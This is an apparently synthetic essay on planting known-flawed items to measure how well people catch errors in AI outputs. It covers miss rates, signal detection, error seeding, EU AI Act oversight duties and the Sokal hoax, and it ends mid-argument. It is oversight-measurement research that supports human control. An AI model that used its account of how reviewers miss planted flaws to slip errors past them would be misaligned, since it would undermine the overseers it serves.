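# Planted Submissions as a Test of Human Oversight of AI Outputs

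## What a planted submission is and why overseers of AI would be tested with one

A planted submission is a piece of work that a tester has made or altered and then slipped in among the ordinary work that someone else is checking. Because the tester prepared it, the tester knows whether it is flawed. It is usually called a *planted item*, or plant, for short. The person whose judgement is being tested is the *evaluator*, such as a referee at a scientific journal or an employee who approves an AI system's output. Academics have tried such tests on journals for about fifty years. Interest in testing people who oversee AI this way is newer, and stems from a weakness in the figures that organisations already collect.

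Suppose an AI system drafts letters to an insurance company's customers, and a reviewer approves 98% of them. This is her *approval rate*, and it counts good and bad letters together. She could be a careful reader of excellent letters, or she could be clicking "approve" all day and occasionally rejecting a letter for a clumsy opening. To find out which, her manager needs her *miss rate*, the share of flawed letters she approves, and her *false alarm rate*, the share of sound letters she rejects. Here are three imaginary reviewers who each read 1,000 letters and approve 980.

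| Reviewer | Flawed letters among the 1,000 | Flawed letters approved | Sound letters rejected | Approval rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| C | 200 | 180 | 0 | 98% | 90% | 0% |

If *p* is the share of letters with a flaw, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p* × *m*

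and the manager has one equation with three unknowns. Rereading the 20 rejected letters would expose B, who threw out good work. It would not separate A from C, because both rejected 20 letters that deserved it. The difference between them lies in the approved pile, where nobody is looking.

If the manager adds 50 letters that each state a wrong refund, A should reject nearly all of them, C about five, and B none. This assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as *natural errors*, which arise in ordinary work. Much depends on that assumption, and on the signal detection calculations that combine the two error rates. The manager can also plant letters known to be sound, to measure the false alarm rate and avoid rewarding a reviewer who rejects everything.

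*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more material than they can review, expresses the same difficulty in symbols. If *V* items arrive, each with probability *p* of containing an error, and reviewers detect an error with probability *d*, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). Its feedback responds only to the errors it sees. Reviewers A and C both find 20 errors, A because errors are rare and C because she catches one in ten. Better AI does not solve the problem either, because, Naito argues, reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of the few that remain.

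### Whose judgement is at stake

The people who check AI outputs do different jobs. Raters score or rank a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that score well, so the model can come to make an error more often if raters like it. Reviewers read AI-written code or text before it reaches a product or a customer. Officials decide whether to confirm decisions that an automated system proposes.

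Spain's VioGén system is a case of the last kind. It scores the risk to victims of gender violence, and the protection a victim receives depends on the score, which police officers may change. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that worked by reverse engineering, found that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases and concluded that the decision is in effect left to the algorithm. That may well be right, but the 95% figure doesn't establish it, because officers would also keep 95% of scores if the system erred in 5% of cases and they corrected every error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, and the time they spend, but warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight either.

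An evaluator's own views may also affect what gets through. An item is *congenial* when it agrees with the evaluator's beliefs, hopes or interests. Suppose a reviewer of AI-written research summaries favours a higher minimum wage. The tester writes two summaries with the same statistical error, one concluding that a wage rise eliminated no jobs and the other that it eliminated many. These form a *matched pair*, two versions of an item that share a flaw but differ in whether they are congenial. No reviewer should see both versions, because that could expose the test. With enough pairs and reviewers, the tester can calculate the *congeniality effect*, which is how much more often evaluators approve the flawed item in its congenial version. The tester can't calculate this from a single congenial fake that gets through, because the same evaluator might have approved the uncongenial version too.

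It also matters what the evaluator knows about the test. In a *blind test* the evaluator cannot tell the test from ordinary work, while in a *declared test* the evaluator knows it is a test. Many studies fall between the two. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had experts check an AI system's scores for teaching videos and warned them that the assistant could be wrong, but did not mention that the researchers had falsified some scores. A blind test can also stop being blind partway through. In an experiment on AI-written code by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant learned halfway through that a solution had failed, decided "there might be a trap in the questions", and by their own account checked more thoroughly from then on.

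### Missing a flaw and letting it pass

An evaluator might approve a planted submission for at least two reasons. They may have missed the flaw, or they may have noticed it and approved the item anyway. These problems need very different remedies, but the log records the same approval for both.

The coding experiment followed each check step by step as thirty-six people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. One such task called for a running total of a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed it.

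Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. They relied on the compulsory check alone in six of these, did something generic such as asking the agent to check its own work in 23, and tested for a plausible but different problem in five. In five more failures they produced evidence of the defect but did not understand it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Most failures in this study therefore happened before participants had any evidence of the defect to notice. Doing more than the compulsory check was a poor sign of scrutiny, since participants did so in 65 of the 71 cases. Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped much either, because they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five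 after 34 of the 43 failures.

None of those participants had much reason to approve a fault they understood, but officials sometimes do. Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk there could notice a wrong profile and still leave it unchanged. If such a clerk confirmed a planted wrong profile, testers would learn something about the office, but perhaps nothing about the clerk's attention. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore calls for overseers to have both the authority to decide freely and the time to use it.

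A test can separate the two explanations if it records what evaluators noticed as well as what they decided. Dong and colleagues recorded both. Their 12 experts first scored the videos alone, then saw the AI scores, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. Yet they revised their own ratings about as rarely after a planted error (21% of the time) as after a correct score (17%), which the researchers take to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. This is weak evidence that overseers let known errors pass, because someone who has already given a sensible score ought to keep it after seeing a wrong one from a machine. A test of overseers whose job is to block bad outputs would have to record whether the output went through.

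### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives these distinctions some legal weight. Its Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces.

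These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Firms that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the only one published for high-risk systems covered quality management. The standard on human oversight was still a draft, which the German standards body DIN listed as open for comment until 7 October in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

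Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do. It does not mention a miss rate or require anyone to measure one. A regulator could therefore read "effectively" as requiring either the right conditions or results, and planted items matter much more on the second reading. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends something similar to planted items in a non-binding guide to the article. To counter automation bias, it suggests building a "forced error mode" into the system to test the people who will use it.

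### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the ways of testing oversight as a continuum. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. At the other end, researchers have overseers monitor a system for a set period and observe whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when they should, and override bad decisions accurately. The researchers might also compare arrangements, such as several ways of explaining the system's outputs, to find the one that helps most.

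Checklists take little effort, but an overseer can catch nothing even when every answer is "yes". Langer and colleagues also acknowledge the drawbacks of testing. Designing and interpreting the studies requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, a single study is often not enough, and it is unclear whether a firm must start again after each software update or change of staff. Results may not carry over between settings, because supervising a self-driving car requires long vigilance, whereas hiring and credit decisions may call for training in ethical reasoning. Some harms also have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Langer and colleagues tentatively propose combining the two methods, using empirical tests where a checklist leaves the matter unclear.

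Planted items ease the problem of the missing right answer because the tester puts the flaw there, but only for flaws that competent people would agree on. Tests therefore tend to use wrong refunds and broken code rather than unfair treatment. Even then, agreement takes work. Dong and colleagues altered 34 AI scores and had to discard eight as invalid after screening. Results also still depend on context, including which flaw is planted. In the coding experiment, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an auditor who happened to choose the easy task would have reported very different results. Adding a few prepared items to an existing queue is surely cheaper than a laboratory study, though somebody still has to make them, keep them secret and remove them before they do harm.

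Most of the experience with planted items comes from outside AI. Much of it comes from *stings*, which send planted items to an institution without its knowledge. The physicist Alan Sokal's hoax article of 1996 and the "grievance studies" papers of 2018 flattered the editors who received them, and other testers have sent one bad manuscript to many journals at once. Randomised experiments with referees are closer to the matched pair, because they can vary a paper's conclusion while keeping its faults the same. Airports and laboratories routinely plant items that aren't designed to please anyone, and have had to deal with staff who learn to recognise the test. Evidence on people who check AI outputs is more recent, and few studies combine a known flaw with a message the evaluator wants to hear.

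## What a planted-item test can and cannot estimate

If a reviewer approves 15 of 50 planted letters, her miss rate on those letters is 30%. The tester can't tell from that count alone why she missed them, how many natural errors she lets through, or whether she works the same way on days without plants.

### Discrimination and leniency

Two reviewers might each miss 30% of flawed letters for different reasons. One struggles to tell a wrong refund from a right one, while the other can usually tell but rejects a letter only when she is almost certain. *Signal detection theory* separates these two problems. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They distinguish an overseer's *sensitivity*, meaning how well she detects errors, from her *response bias*, meaning how readily she reports an error given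 the evidence she perceives. They count unfair outputs as errors too.

The theory assumes that each item gives the evaluator an impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed items look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, so a sound letter with an odd phrase can look worse than a flawed one that reads smoothly. The evaluator draws a line somewhere and rejects everything that looks worse. Her sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average flawed item and the average sound one, in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, *c*, is the position of her line relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive *c* means that she is lenient and a negative *c* that she is strict. If *m* is her miss rate and *f* her false alarm rate,

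*d′* = z(1 − *m*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ [z(1 − *m*) + z(*f*)]

where z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose evaluators read summaries of minimum-wage research. When they like the conclusion, they approve 60% of the flawed summaries and 95% of the sound ones, but when they dislike it, they approve only 30% of the flawed ones and 70% of the sound ones. The last row of the table changes one of these figures.

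| Summaries | Flawed ones approved | Sound ones approved | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncongenial | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Congenial | 60% | 95% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Congenial, with fewer sound ones approved | 60% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.39 |

These evaluators miss flawed summaries twice as often when they agree with the conclusion, because they are more lenient. They approve nearly every summary whose conclusion they like, and reject 30% of the sound summaries among the rest. They tell flawed from sound at least as well when they agree (*d′* is 1.39, against 1.05 when they don't). A tester who had planted only flawed summaries might instead decide that agreement makes people worse at spotting errors.

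In the last row, the evaluators miss as many flawed congenial summaries as in the row above, but approve only 70% of the sound ones. Their *d′* falls to 0.27, which means they can barely tell sound summaries from flawed ones. A tester who plants only flawed items can't distinguish these two cases, because the miss rates are 60% and 30% in both. The tester therefore also needs sound control items, in congenial and uncongenial versions, which makes a two-by-two design with four kinds of item. The two cases call for different remedies. Lenient evaluators might do better if they had to judge the method before seeing the conclusion, whereas evaluators who can't see the flaw need training, time or better tools.

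Leniency towards agreeable conclusions is not automatically a bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best place to draw the line. An evaluator should reject an item when the evidence of error, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(probability that the item is sound ÷ probability that it is flawed) × (stakes of judging a sound item correctly ÷ stakes of judging a flawed item correctly)

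Someone with good reasons to believe that minimum wage rises cost few jobs should expect more mistakes among summaries that report heavy job losses, and should read those more suspiciously. In the psychologist Michael Mahoney's 1977 experiment, referees judged the same methods more kindly when the results suited them, which could be explained the same way. A two-by-two test measures how far an evaluator's standard for accepting a summary shifts with its conclusion, but not whether the shift is justified, which depends on how good the evaluator's reasons were.

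Testing reviewers only on flawed items can be misleading, as results from AI reviewers show. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on judging hardware designs written in code, using 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so a test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 higher. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Haiku.

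An evaluator who rejects many submissions will reject some flawed ones without noticing the flaw. Another model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A tester who wants to count detections should therefore ask for the reason along with the verdict.

The tester's labels can also be wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and found six in which the "buggy" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the missed bugs in the original set, so leaving them in would have roughly doubled the reviewers' measured miss rate.

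The formulas assume that evaluators' impressions of flawed and sound items follow normal curves with the same spread. One pair of error rates isn't enough to check this assumption. Asking evaluators how confident they are in each verdict helps, because their answers show how the error rates would change if they drew the line elsewhere. The formulas also give no finite estimate when an evaluator catches every plant, since z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half an item to the count of catches and one to the total, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31, or 98.4%.

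### Natural errors that got through

The manager uses planted letters mainly to learn about the other letters. Programmers have had a method for this, called *error seeding*, since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to the software engineer Harlan Mills and traces it to wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population. In software, a tester adds known errors to a program, and the share of them that a second person finds shows how thorough the search was.

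Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 plants and also 140 natural errors. If they catch natural errors at the same 70% rate, there must have been 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 of them, and 60 got through. More generally,

natural errors = natural errors caught ÷ (share of plants caught × *r*)

where *r* is how easy natural errors are to catch compared with plants. The estimate of 200 takes *r* to be 1. If natural errors are half as easy to catch, reviewers found only 35% of them, so there were 400 and 260 got through. The reviewers' record would look the same in both cases, with 70 plants and 140 natural errors caught. The whole estimate rests on the assumption that the plants are representative, in the sense that reviewers find them about as easy to catch as natural errors.

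Mahmud tested that assumption. Forty-two of the hardware designs had both a real bug, which a language model had made while writing the code, and an artificial one, which altered a single operation in the correct version. The 12 AI reviewers missed the real bugs 28 times out of 504 and the artificial ones 9 times out of 504. Mahmud suggests that the artificial bugs were easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits inside code that a model generated to look right. If that is the reason, errors planted among AI outputs may also be easier to catch than natural ones, which tend to come in fluent surroundings too.

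The difference in catch rates, 94% for real bugs and 98% for artificial ones, matters for the seeding estimate. Someone who had only the artificial bugs to go by would divide the 476 real bugs caught by 0.982 and conclude that there had been about 485, of which nine escaped. In fact, 28 escaped. The estimate of the total is only 4% too low, but the estimate of the number that escaped, which is what the manager wants to know, is too low by a factor of three.

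*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a larger gap. AI code reviewers scored 0.847 on artificial samples and 0.066 on real code changes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. But scores also dropped fifteenfold between small and large changes, so length may explain part of the gap.

Plants can also be harder to catch than natural errors. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared 38 real faults in a European Space Agency program with faults that engineers had written by hand for seven smaller programs. On average, a single automated test exposed a real fault 14% of the time and a handmade one 3.5% of the time. The engineers had tried to make their faults realistic, but the researchers who commissioned them then discarded the 38% that were easiest to detect. All the real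 faults came from one program, so other features of that program might explain some of the difference. Still, an auditor who discards plants for being "too obvious" could similarly overestimate how many natural errors escape.

Individual errors vary in difficulty, even when planted and natural errors are equally hard on average. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test with 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, each version containing one planted error. Planted and natural errors both ranged from easy to very hard to locate, and the experimenters took this as support for treating them as roughly comparable. But errors of the same type were not equally difficult, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

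According to the Air Force report, such variation can push the estimate either way. If some errors are harder for everyone, searchers find the easy ones, and the estimate is too low because it covers only those. If the tester plants errors of a kind that searchers don't look for, they find few of them and the estimate is too high. The report's remedy is to sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 easy planted errors and 25 of 50 hard ones, along with 60 easy and 80 hard natural errors. The separate estimates are about 67 easy natural errors and 160 hard ones, or 227 in total, compared with 200 if the groups are pooled. The remedy works only if the tester can tell which group an error belongs to and has planted some of every kind that matters.

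It helps to plant copies of errors that an AI system has actually made. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers, recommends weighting the results by how common each type of error is in a random sample of real papers. The sample has to be random because a firm's log of past mistakes contains only the ones somebody caught. Somebody then has to examine the sampled items much more thoroughly than the reviewers do. This takes a lot of work, but it is the only way to learn *r*. An audit that skips it should probably report the miss rate on plants and not estimate how many natural errors escaped.

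The evaluator must also be able to see the planted flaw. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues and distinguishes whether a cue is accessible from whether the overseer can detect it. If a reviewer's screen shows a letter but not the customer's account, she may miss a refund error more because she lacks that information than because she is poor at detecting errors.

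Unrepresentative plants distort comparisons less than they distort totals. Both versions in a matched pair contain the same flaw, so a difference in approval can't come from one flaw being easier to spot than the other. But the congeniality effect measured with plants may differ in size from the effect for natural errors. For example, if a plant is so blatant that everyone rejects both versions, the measured effect will be zero however partisan the evaluators are.

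### How many plants a test needs

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If an evaluator catches all *n* plants, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With 30 plants and no misses, her true miss rate could be nearly 10%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 plants with no misses.

Comparing two groups of items also takes many judgements. With the numbers below, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, if every judgement is independent.

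| Difference to detect | Judgements needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Miss rates of 60% and 30% | about 40 |
| Miss rates of 20% and 10% | about 200 |

The miss rate doubles in both rows, but detecting the smaller gap takes five times as many judgements. These figures cover only flawed items. With the sound controls included, the two-by-two design needs about 160 judgements for the first row and 800 for the second.

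Even that may not be enough to show what caused the misses. In the minimum wage example, 40 judgements of each of the four kinds would reveal the change in leniency, since *c* moves by nearly four standard errors. The difference in *d′* between 1.05 and 1.39 would be smaller than one standard error, and detecting it would take about 640 judgements of each kind. A fall to 0.27 would be easier to detect, requiring about 90 of each kind. A modest test can therefore show that evaluators became more lenient and rule out a severe loss of discrimination, but it can't show that their discrimination stayed the same.

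Repeated judgements by one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because a strict reviewer tends to be strict every time. If each person gives *k* judgements and any two by the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* judgements are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judgements from each of four people are worth about 14. Giving each person both congenial and uncongenial items helps because a reviewer's general strictness then cancels out of the comparison, though how much she is swayed by agreeing with an item does not.

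Confidence intervals can be too narrow when analysts treat repeated results from the same person as independent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, demonstrates this in simulations with 16 workers who did 15 tasks each and differed in how much the AI helped them. A method that treated all 240 tasks as independent produced "95%" confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that recalculated the result with each worker left out in turn reached 95%. Repeating the same few plants causes a similar problem. If 200 people all judge the same three flaws, the tester learns a lot about those flaws but little about others.

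Individual reviewers' scores are especially unreliable when each reviewer sees only a few plants. Lijo considers tasks that an AI system gets right 80% of the time and counts a task as reliable if at least nine of ten attempts succeed. By luck alone, 38% of the tasks pass, with an average score of 93%. The same arithmetic applies to reviewers who each see ten plants and have an 80% chance of catching each one. Some would score much higher than others despite being equally good, and the high scorers would average about 80% on the next test.

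Planting more items does not make them more representative of natural errors. In the seeding example, chance variation in the 70 catches out of 100 gives a range of about 180 to 230 natural errors. Planting 1,000 items would narrow that range considerably, but if the plants were twice as easy to catch as natural errors, the true number would still be about 400.

### How planting changes what people do

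A thorough check is worth the time only if errors are common or serious enough. Lijo calculates the threshold for a brief containing nine figures from company accounts. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. A missed error takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to fix. Checking every figure is therefore better than checking none when the chance that the brief contains an error exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

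Suppose the same time figures apply to the insurance letters from the previous section. With 20 flawed letters in 1,000, the error rate is 2%, so skipping a check loses 12 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes a check takes. If the manager adds 50 flawed letters, 70 of the 1,050 are now wrong, or 6.7%, and skipping a check loses 40 minutes on average. A reviewer who knew the error rate and wanted to minimize the total time lost would now check every letter. The test would record excellent detection, even though the same reviewer approves letters unread in an ordinary week.

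The change is less abrupt if she can check partially, but it is still large. In Lijo's more general model, the chance of finding a flaw rises with the time spent looking, quickly at first and then more slowly. Checking starts to pay once the error rate exceeds

average time to find a flaw ÷ (cost of an escaped flaw − cost of repairing a caught one)

Suppose a flaw takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and a missed one still counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The threshold error rate is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. When the error rate is above that threshold, the best miss rate is the threshold divided by the error rate. At 2% errors, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on each letter and miss 42% of the flaws. At 6.7%, she should spend about ten minutes and miss 13%. Plants that raise the error rate from 2% to 6.7% would therefore cut her miss rate by more than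 two-thirds without making her any more able or conscientious.

Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, but the formula for the best line includes them. The extra plants reduce the odds that a letter is sound from 49:1 to 14:1, so a sensible reviewer becomes stricter. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 whose best line was at the midpoint before the test would have missed 16% of flawed letters and rejected 16% of sound ones. If she moves the line to suit the new odds, she will miss 5% and reject 35%. Her *d′* is still 2, which is a good reason to report it alongside the miss rate.

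All this depends on what the reviewer believes about the error rate. Lijo tested how such beliefs affect an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using instructions that stated the costs and the share of drafts containing an error. At a stated rate of 2%, three in four reviews checked nothing. At 5%, where the two options cost nearly the same, 54% checked every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did. When the stated rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. None did when the instructions were accurate. This shows that a model can follow the arithmetic in its instructions, but it is not evidence that people do the same. People do tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but this may be for other reasons.

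In a blind test, a reviewer can learn that the error rate has risen only from the errors she finds. A reviewer who approves everything unread finds none, so even hundreds of planted letters would not change her habits. A careful reviewer notices that the letters have got worse and becomes more careful still. Planting therefore affects good reviewers more than bad ones and exaggerates the difference between them. If the manager announces the programme, everyone can adjust at once. Announcing it may be a good way to improve checking, but the test then no longer measures how people checked before.

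Signal detection theory also does not treat unread items separately. A reviewer who examines 30% of letters perfectly and approves the rest unread will reject 30% of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. She would score as extremely lenient, though she rejects every flawed letter she reads. A log of whether she opened the customer's account would reveal the problem much faster than *d′*.

The obvious precaution is to plant few flawed items, but a precise estimate needs many. With 20 natural errors in 1,000 letters, the manager can add at most 26 flawed ones before the error rate passes 4.5%. Spreading 50 plants over 5,000 letters would keep it at about 3%. A test that can distinguish miss rates of 20% and 10% needs about 400 flawed plants, and if these are to make up no more than 1% of the queue, the queue must hold 40,000 items. A large insurer could reach that number by pooling its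 reviewers over several months, but an office that handles a few hundred decisions a year would have to settle for detecting only large effects or test its staff away from their ordinary work.

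## Single hoaxes that flattered their editors: Sokal and the grievance studies papers

The best-known academic sting used a single planted item. In spring 1996, *Social Text*, a left-wing American journal of cultural studies, published an essay on quantum gravity by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. Three weeks later, Sokal announced in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* (1996) that the essay was a parody. In 2018, three other hoaxers revealed that they had sent 20 bogus papers to journals in gender studies and related fields. In both cases, the hoaxers deliberately wrote what they thought the editors would like and believed that this was why their work was accepted.

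### How *Social Text* came to print Sokal's essay

Sokal wanted to know whether a leading journal would "publish an article liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions. He called this an "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment.

Sokal built the essay around the silliest quotations he could find about mathematics and physics from prominent French and American intellectuals, as he explained in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (Sokal, 1997). He praised the quotations and invented a nonsensical argument to connect them. Every work he cited existed, and he quoted accurately. He also put in mistakes that he thought any undergraduate in physics or mathematics would recognise. For example, he presented the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea, as a cutting-edge theory of quantum gravity. He likened the axiom of equality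 in set theory to equality in feminist politics, although the axiom states only that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements.

Readers could see other flaws without knowing any physics. In the second paragraph Sokal declared, without argument, that physical reality (not just our theories of it) is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". By the end he had moved from quantum gravity to progressive politics, with no reasoning in between, and was calling for a new mathematics to serve a "liberatory science". He considered these gaps sillier than the technical blunders. Literary scholars could understandably miss an error in set theory, but they ought to notice when an essay has no argument.

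No physicist read the essay before it appeared. *Social Text* did not use outside referees, and its editors decided together what to print. Andrew Ross, a co-editor, described what happened in a statement that Windward (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *Re: Sokal article*. The editors found the essay "a little hokey", and would have thought it sophomoric or outdated if a humanist or social scientist had written it. They took it for a physicist's earnest attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy, and the attempt seemed worth encouraging. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes, but he resisted. The essay then sat in "limbo", as Ross put it, until the editors planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute between scientists and academics who study science as a social activity. They thought the essay might be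 of interest there as an outsider's view.

By this account, the editors never judged the essay's quality as scholarship. Ross described *Social Text* as a journal of political opinion and cultural analysis that also considered fiction and interviews, and wrote that the essay interested them as a "document" of how physicists turn to philosophy. If so, they did not make quite the mistake Sokal accused them of, because they printed the essay without vouching for it, as a newspaper does with readers' letters.

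In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal wrote that the editors' explanations, if true, might be more damning than the incident itself, and that parts of their chronology conflicted with letters and emails he had kept. Bruce Robbins, the other co-editor, remembers a warmer reception than Ross described. Thirty years later, in *Belittled Magazine*, Robbins recalls that the essay got only four readings, all positive, and calls accepting it "a dumb mistake".

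Ross in any case concedes much of what Sokal was trying to show in his defence of the journal. The editors liked having a physicist on their side, whatever they made of the physics. The literary scholar Franco Moretti summed this up as publishing Sokal "not because he is interesting, but because he says we are", in one of the letters in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996).

The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller wrote in the same collection that the editors had been unable to tell a spoof from a real argument, or perhaps had been so eager to count a physicist as one of their own that they printed something they thought hokey. The published essay looks the same whether the editors missed its flaws or noticed them and let them pass. Written comments from before the decision might have settled the question. But Social Text's *Peer Review* (2009) describes the conversations in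 which the editors weighed submissions as ephemeral, and every account of the discussion of Sokal's essay dates from after the hoax was exposed.

### What one acceptance proves

By 1997 Sokal thought that some of his supporters had claimed too much. He wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the mere fact of publication. In his view, it proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty by printing an article on quantum physics that they could not understand, without consulting anyone who could. It did not prove that cultural studies was nonsense, or even that its standards were generally lax. This was a much more modest claim than the one he made in 1996, that the result showed intellectual laziness in "some fashionable sectors of the American academic Left".

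The acceptance of Sokal's essay proves that such an essay can get past editors, which is useful to know if they had thought it impossible, but it does not show how often this happens. A board that accepts one such essay in 20 would still have had a 5% chance of accepting Sokal's, so at 95% confidence his result rules out only acceptance rates below 5%. Even that limit applies only to *Social Text*, because Sokal chose the journal himself, and one hand-picked journal cannot represent a field. Rejected hoaxes also seldom make the news, so the public hears mostly about the ones that worked.

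Sokal put more weight on the essay's content. The quotations were genuine, and readers should know if eminent writers talk nonsense about mathematics. But pointing this out is ordinary criticism of published work, and it would have been just as valid if *Social Text* had rejected the essay.

Sokal was less cautious about causes, and still wrote in 1997 that the editors had accepted the essay "solely because" it came from an ally with convenient credentials, flattered their preconceptions and attacked their enemies. Robbins, one of the editors, had made the remark about credentials first, which gives it some support. But the essay had all these features at once, so its acceptance can't show which of them mattered, or whether the editors needed any of them. Testing each explanation would require a different comparison.

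| Possible reason for the acceptance | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The editors liked the essay's politics | The same nonsense with a conservative conclusion |
| The author was a physicist | The same essay under a literary scholar's name |
| The editors could not judge the physics | The same essay without the technical language |
| The editors accepted most of what they received | Sound and unsound essays on unrelated subjects |

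There is some evidence that the author's credentials affected how readers judged the essay. Ross admitted that the editors would have thought less of it if a humanist had written it. In 2009 the sociologist Robb Willer had undergraduates read Sokal's essay, telling some that another student had written it and others that the author was a famous academic. The students who thought a famous academic had written it rated it higher for quality and intelligibility. Both groups read the same text, so the difference came from what they believed about the author, though editors might not respond as students did.

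The evidence about politics is weaker. After the hoax, Sokal sent *Social Text* a serious essay explaining why he had done it. Robbins wanted to print it, but after two three-hour meetings the editors rejected it. They may have done so because they found its politics uncongenial, but some of them also thought the hoax an unforgivable breach of ethics. Robbins also recalls that they once rejected his own essay on the philosopher Richard Rorty because their readers were not interested enough in liberals. Both rejections are consistent with politics affecting what the journal published, but neither involved a comparison of papers that differed only in their politics. They also don't show whether the editors would have spotted nonsense that annoyed them.

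The tester first has to show that the planted item really is bad. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) raised this problem with an example close to the minimum wage summaries in the previous section. Weinberg imagined a union economist who sends a conservative magazine arguments against raising the minimum wage that he believes are false. If the magazine prints them, this proves little, because the arguments might be good even though the economist doesn't believe them.

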